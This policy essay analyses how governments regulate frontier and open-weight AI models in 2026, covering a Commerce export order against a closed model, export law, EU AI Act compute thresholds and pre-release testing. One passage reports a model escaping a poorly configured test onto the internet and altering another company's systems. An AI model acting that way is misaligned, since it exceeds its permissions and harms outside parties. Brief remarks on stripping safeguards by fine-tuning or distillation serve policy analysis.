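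On 26 June Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards.

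Anthropic could do all this within three weeks because it held the weights. Moonshot could not have done the same with K3 after publishing its weights.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce gave two legal grounds for the order: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes using these grounds against every foreign person in the world as "without precedent".

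Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might try to control:

- **The weights.** They fit export law best because the file is the technology. But API customers never receive it, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **Dangerous outputs.** An answer might count as controlled technology if someone needs the information in it to build, for example, a hacking tool that is itself under export control.
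- **Access to the running model.** This is the hardest to fit into the law, and it is what the order restricted.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

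The government could answer that access lets a foreign company distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* persuasively replies that the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States leaves out object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot's answers one either.

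On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. The order still worked, because Anthropic obeyed it within hours. The November chip rule has a stronger legal basis, because it ties the licence to a physical chip and doesn't treat remote use as an export.

### Where export controls can reach open weights

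Khawam (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something that many people need and few companies supply. Advanced chips clearly qualify, but published weights do not, because anyone can copy them. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available.

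An American developer's weights are easiest to control before release, while they are still a private file. But requiring a licence to publish could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system in case they are. Just Security published the more practical objection that export controls would end open access, by forcing developers to check who was downloading a model, and would do little about misuse by Americans.

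The United States cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations. According to ComplexDiscovery, the list mainly restricts what others may send to a listed company. A listing would therefore make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips but would not, by itself, stop Airbnb from running a Chinese model. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* is less accurate in claiming that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a company's technology.

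Sanctions could go further and bar Americans from dealing with a developer. That would affect a host with a contract to sell K3, but it might affect a company like Airbnb much less, since it only downloaded the weights.

Hosting companies are a better target for regulation. Lawfare described proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such a rule would work much better for K3 than for a model that people can run on their own laptops.

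### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union regulates the developer's decision more directly. Its AI Act gives companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU four basic duties:

1. Keep technical documentation about the model.
2. Give information to companies that build products on it.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training data.

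A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements but not the others. Llama 4 and Kimi K3 probably don't qualify for this exemption, because their licences restrict who may use them or how.

The exemption does not apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model as posing it. The developer then has all four basic duties and must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

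A common rule of thumb shows which models cross the line:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion of its weights on each token, and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens. That training took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token and would exceed the threshold after only 16 trillion tokens. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, a smaller model, on more than twice that many, so K3 is very probably above the threshold.

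K3 would have had to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in the American rule of January 2025. Even if Moonshot had been an American company with a closed model, the rule might not have covered K3, one of the most capable models of 2026. A compute threshold is easy to check before anyone has tested a model, but it doesn't account for gains in efficiency. The Commission is reviewing its own threshold.

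An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the main rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties began for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the EU market before August 2025 must comply |
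| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The main high-risk rules begin, in two stages |

The Commission can therefore already act against the developer of a model like K3. It can demand documents and tests and ask for a recall, but a recall would not delete anyone's copy. It may also be able to act against some later users, because a company that fine-tunes a model on a large enough scale can become a provider with its own duties.

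### Voluntary vetting in the United States

The June executive order created a programme in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out using the programme to create mandatory licensing. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that officials finalised the details in August but had not published them by September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

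People familiar with the White House's plan to vet AI models told Politico that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would qualify for testing. Open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

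The "voluntary" arrangement seems less than voluntary for closed developers. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no developer can safely refuse such a request after what happened to Anthropic, and that secret standards leave room for favouritism. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to write the rules, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

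The exemption creates a bad incentive, because a developer that publishes its weights avoids a review it might face if it kept them private, even though keeping them private would let it fix problems after launch.

### How three policies would affect different developers

Governments could require tests before release, continue with voluntary access, or use public money to encourage open models. These policies would have different effects on closed laboratories such as Anthropic, on American companies that publish weights, and on Chinese companies such as Moonshot.

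| Policy | Closed US laboratory | US developer publishing weights | Chinese developer publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release | Pass with its safeguards running; fix problems and try again | Pass with the safeguards removed, or keep the weights private | Pass to reach American hosts and customers; could still publish in China |
| Voluntary access for the US government | Up to 30 days' early access, under pressure to agree | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
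| Public support for open models | Nothing, but more competition | Accept money, data or computing power, perhaps with conditions | Nothing, but more competition |

Mandatory tests would change the least for Anthropic. It already shares models with the government before release, and it has called for a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The main differences are that it would know the standard in advance and would have a real chance of failing.

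The change would be much bigger for a company like Meta. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a badly configured test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to exempt the new model from review because Meta decided to publish its weights.

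Critics object that testing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This isn't very convincing, since a closed developer can refuse to offer fine-tuning, and distillation produces a different model. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test what the model can do without them. An American developer would then need to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights, because trained refusals wouldn't help the model pass.

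For Moonshot, the tests would be a condition of doing business in the United States. MacCarthy argues that a ban on models that fail would apply to Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that most businesses would avoid a model they could get only from illegal sources. He compares this to gun control, which doesn't have to disarm every criminal to be useful. But a ban, like liability for hosts, would restrict large models much more than small ones.

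MacCarthy accepts that offshore hosts would remain a problem and wants China to cooperate on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more influence in talks with China if developers had to pass American tests to sell in the United States. That is plausible for Chinese companies that want American customers, but a developer that gives its weights away and earns little from Americans would lose less by staying out of the American market.

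Public support is the least demanding policy for everyone involved. The administration's AI Action Plan called for more investment in open models, although a Just Security article noted that the executive branch has limited resources and influence in this area. Another Just Security article warned that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups toward Chinese models without slowing China down. Slow or expensive tests could have a similar but milder effect, since American developers would have to wait while their Chinese rivals released models.

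The government could reduce that cost by paying for the tests. It could also make them a condition of public funding. A developer that accepts subsidised computing power would then have to let outsiders test its model, with the safeguards removed, before publishing the weights.
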